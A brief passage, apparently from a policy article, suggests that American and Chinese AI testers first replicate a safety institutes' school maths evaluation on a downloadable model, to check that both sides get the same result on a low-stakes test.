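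American and Chinese testers could start with the much easier task of repeating the safety institutes' school maths exercise on a model that anyone can download. This would show whether the two sides can get the same answer on a low-stakes test, without involving weapons knowledge or secret models.
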